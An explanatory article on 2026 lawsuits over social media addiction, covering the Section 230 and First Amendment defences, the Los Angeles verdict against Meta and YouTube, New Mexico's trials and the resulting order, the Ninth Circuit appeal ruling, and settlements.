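Platforms have two main defences. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which says a platform may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of content that someone else provided. Federal courts in California ask whether the alleged duty would require the company to monitor other people's content. If a parent sues because Instagram left up a video promoting self-harm, it would, so Section 230 bars the claim. If the parent sues because Instagram sends children notifications at 2 a.m., Meta could fix the problem without reviewing any posts. Claimants therefore attack features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and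 notifications. Ranking is harder to classify, because the platform chooses the ranking objective but other people write the posts.

The second defence is the First Amendment, which protects editorial decisions about what to publish and how prominently.

The *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court summarises several rulings that allowed design claims to proceed despite Section 230. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who accidentally hanged herself after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from certain claims, because the algorithm's recommendations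 were TikTok's own "expressive activity". The court did not find TikTok liable for her death.

*Anderson* helps claimants against a Section 230 defence but may strengthen a First Amendment defence. If a recommendation is the platform's own expression, the platform can argue that the First Amendment protects it. Some claimants try to avoid both defences by describing autoplay as a product feature.

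### The Los Angeles verdict

The claimant in Los Angeles, a young woman, said she had become addicted to Meta's and YouTube's platforms as a child and that this had harmed her mental health. The judge allowed a trial because her claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues", according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). On 25 March the jury found both companies liable for designing addictive products and awarded $6 million in total.

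On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, disputing the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

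Population studies would seldom be enough to prove what caused one person's harm. In a 2023 survey in New Mexico, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Even if social media caused the entire difference, 100 of every 136 frequent users with symptoms would have had them anyway, so the chance that social media caused any one student's symptoms would be 36 ÷ 136, or 26%. That chance would exceed 50% only if frequent use more than doubled the risk.

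A claimant therefore needs evidence about herself, such as when her symptoms began, how many hours she spent on the app and whether she improved when she stopped using it. She can also argue that the app made an existing illness worse, a possibility the calculation leaves out.

The jury found that the companies' designs probably played a substantial part in harming this woman. The verdict does not show how many other users the designs harmed, and it does not separate the recommender from the rest of the product. Someone with a different history could lose a case about the same features.

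### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The first trial concerned the state's Unfair Practices Act, which forbids companies from misleading consumers. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. Jurors did not have to find that any of these people had become ill. On 24 March the jury counted 75,000 violations, about 42% of Instagram's average monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, the total was $375 million.

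Causation became central in the second trial, held in May before Judge Bryan Biedscheid without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. On 6 August Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a youth mental health crisis in New Mexico, which had also burdened schools, hospitals and police.

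Meta's internal documents were an important part of the evidence.

- Witnesses described a report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like".
- A 2020 presentation on teenagers described their brains as about 80% mature. It also contained a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then to less time spent.
- A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at hours likely to displace sleep.
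- A 2023 presentation acknowledged that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms".

These documents are good evidence that Meta knew of a risk and kept pursuing engagement. They are weaker evidence that the features made teenagers ill, because they report behaviour associated with problematic use rather than diagnoses.

The evidence on recommendations was more direct for sexual exploitation than for depression, because a platform can log which feature introduced two people but has no such record of what caused a user's depression. In 2019 Meta found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to People You May Know, a feature that suggests accounts.

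For mental health, the state relied heavily on Zachary Ward, an expert in health science. Ward analysed the 2023 survey and concluded that 26% of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. He also estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem for the same reason. The usual formula for the share of cases that an exposure causes is:

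Share = p(R − 1) ÷ (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people exposed, and R is how many times as likely they are to have the problem as people who are not exposed. If half of students used social media more than once an hour, and R were 1.36, the share would be 15%. But the formula treats the whole difference in risk as an effect of social media. If a third of that difference arose because depressed students go online more, R would be 1.24 and the share would fall to 11%. Ward adjusted for other factors recorded in the survey, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish whether the depression or the social media use came first.

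Three experts for Meta testified that studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental health harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the studies together with testimony from doctors, schools and health officials. He also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients. Treating patients does not help anyone separate cause from correlation in a survey, so this is a poor reason to discount the experts. A better reason is that a civil court does not need definitive proof. Biedscheid added that even without percentages like Ward's, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were a "highly probable result" of features that encourage use at all hours.

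Ward's figures also cover all social media, and American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube or TikTok daily than Instagram. Biedscheid held that Meta could be liable without being the only cause, and relied partly on school staff who named Instagram as their biggest problem. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned Tesla a percentage of the fault, but Biedscheid did not calculate one for Meta.

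### What the New Mexico order changes

New Mexico sought $3.7 billion from Meta for the public nuisance (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, on top of the jury's penalties. He cut the state's 15-year plan to five years, refused to make Meta pay for new clinics, and reduced the amount to account for Meta's market share.

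The order grants much less than the state sought. The state had also asked for fundamental changes to Meta's apps and algorithms, and Meta had warned that it might withdraw from New Mexico if the demands were impractical, according to an Associated Press story carried by DRG News (2026).

| Feature | What Meta must do for users under 18 in New Mexico |
|---|---|
| Ranking of posts | Nothing |
| Autoplay and endless scrolling | Nothing |
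| Suggested accounts | Never recommend a minor's account to an adult who is not already connected to it |
| Push notifications | Send none from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, except messages from connections and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hide them unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time limit | Allow at most 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
| Information | Show a weekly banner linking to safety pages, and teach new users about rabbit holes and how to reset the algorithm |

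The order therefore restricts the system that suggests accounts but not the one that ranks posts. The time limit works out to three hours a day. This would affect the heaviest users, since the top 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day on it. Someone who scrolls for two and a half hours every night could continue.

Biedscheid agreed with the state that autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendations facilitate problematic use. He refused to order Meta to change them because they determine how users see other people's posts, so an order might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also thought it unfair to restrict Meta while its competitors kept the same features. He described the state's requests on ranking as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". The state could have proposed a measurable limit, such as a maximum number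 of similar videos in a row, but that would still have faced his objection based on Section 230 and the First Amendment.

The judge's reasoning is in some tension with his ruling on liability. He held that Section 230 did not bar the nuisance claim because the claim concerned design, then cited Section 230 in refusing to order changes to part of that design. Notifications and like counts are easier to separate from content, which explains why he treated them differently from ranking. But an appeals court might decide that if Section 230 prevented him from ordering Meta to change its ranking, it also prevented him from making Meta pay for the effects.

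The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Biedscheid also refused to appoint an independent monitor, so the state will depend largely on reports Meta files every six months. A separate New Mexico case ended in October with an order for Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026)).

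### What the federal appeals court decided

Thousands of similar suits are before one federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She ruled that Section 230 barred some claims about platform features, but she let others continue. Meta appealed immediately, and TikTok joined the appeal.

A party in a federal case normally has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. It can appeal earlier if a ruling conclusively settles a question that is separate from the merits and cannot be effectively reviewed later. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it immunity from suit, meaning a right not to face trial, and that it would lose this right if it had to wait to appeal.

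On 10 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges rejected that argument in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). They held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which a company can still raise on appeal after losing a trial. The other two conditions were not met either, because Gonzalez Rogers had said she might revisit the question and because deciding whether Section 230 applies means examining the details of each claim. The judges therefore dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction.

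More than 3,000 lawsuits could then go ahead, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). But the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Section 230 permits claims about autoplay or ranking, and the limits Gonzalez Rogers had set remained in place. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) makes the same point, although EPIC, a privacy group, had supported the claimants.

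The ruling neither follows nor contradicts *Anderson*, because the Third Circuit decided whether Section 230 covered particular claims about TikTok's recommendations, while the Ninth Circuit decided only when a company may appeal. *Anderson* binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it, as Biedscheid did. If the Ninth Circuit disagrees with *Anderson* after a trial, the US Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to resolve the question.

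### Product defect or editorial choice?

Mike Masnick argues in his Techdirt article that design cannot be separated from content. He imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, but where every post is a video of paint drying. He says nobody would become addicted to it, and concludes that the harm comes from the posts. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design choices and publication decisions "illusory". Masnick also fears for small websites, since even a forum that lists the newest posts first has made a design choice.

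The New Mexico Department of Justice replies that it deliberately sued over Meta's conduct in designing its products, not its role as a publisher. The paint example shows that a feed needs content to do harm, but design can also matter. A car with weak brakes is harmless in a garage, but its maker is still responsible for the brakes. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, people saw less graphic violence even though users could still post the same things.

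Goldman's objection is much stronger for ranking than for notifications. A ranking chooses among other people's posts, so a court that penalises a ranking will influence which posts people see, whereas a rule against waking children at night will not. The worry about small websites is also partly justified, even if they would usually win. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, if a court in the western states wrongly rejects a forum's Section 230 defence at the start of a case, the forum may have to pay for a trial before it can appeal.

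The other criticism is that the verdicts rest on contested science, and researchers do still disagree about how much social media contributes to adolescent depression. A court can't postpone its decision until they agree, and dismissing every claim in the meantime would leave any losses with the users. But jurors hear experts the two sides have chosen, and their verdict adds no data to the scientific dispute.

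### Settlements and the school districts

Many of the cases have ended without a verdict. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures, which ended a trial brought by state attorneys general (Scripps News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*, 2026). A federal judge approved the deal with 29 states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). In October Meta settled with a teenager during another trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Settlements are poor evidence about whether a platform's design caused harm, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of a larger award. They also make the remaining verdicts less representative, since companies can settle the cases they most expect to lose.

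More than 1,600 school districts have sued Meta, Snap and the owners of TikTok and YouTube over disruption and the cost of helping students. A district has more to prove than an individual does, because it must show both that the platforms harmed students and that this harm raised its costs. Breathitt County in Kentucky settled in May 2026, shortly before its trial. In *Taken for a Googley Ride*, Boninger (2026) criticises the county's agreement with Google and YouTube, which entrenches Google's products in its schools and releases the company from responsibility for future harm. She warns that the agreement could become a template for hundreds of other districts and advises them to refuse such terms.
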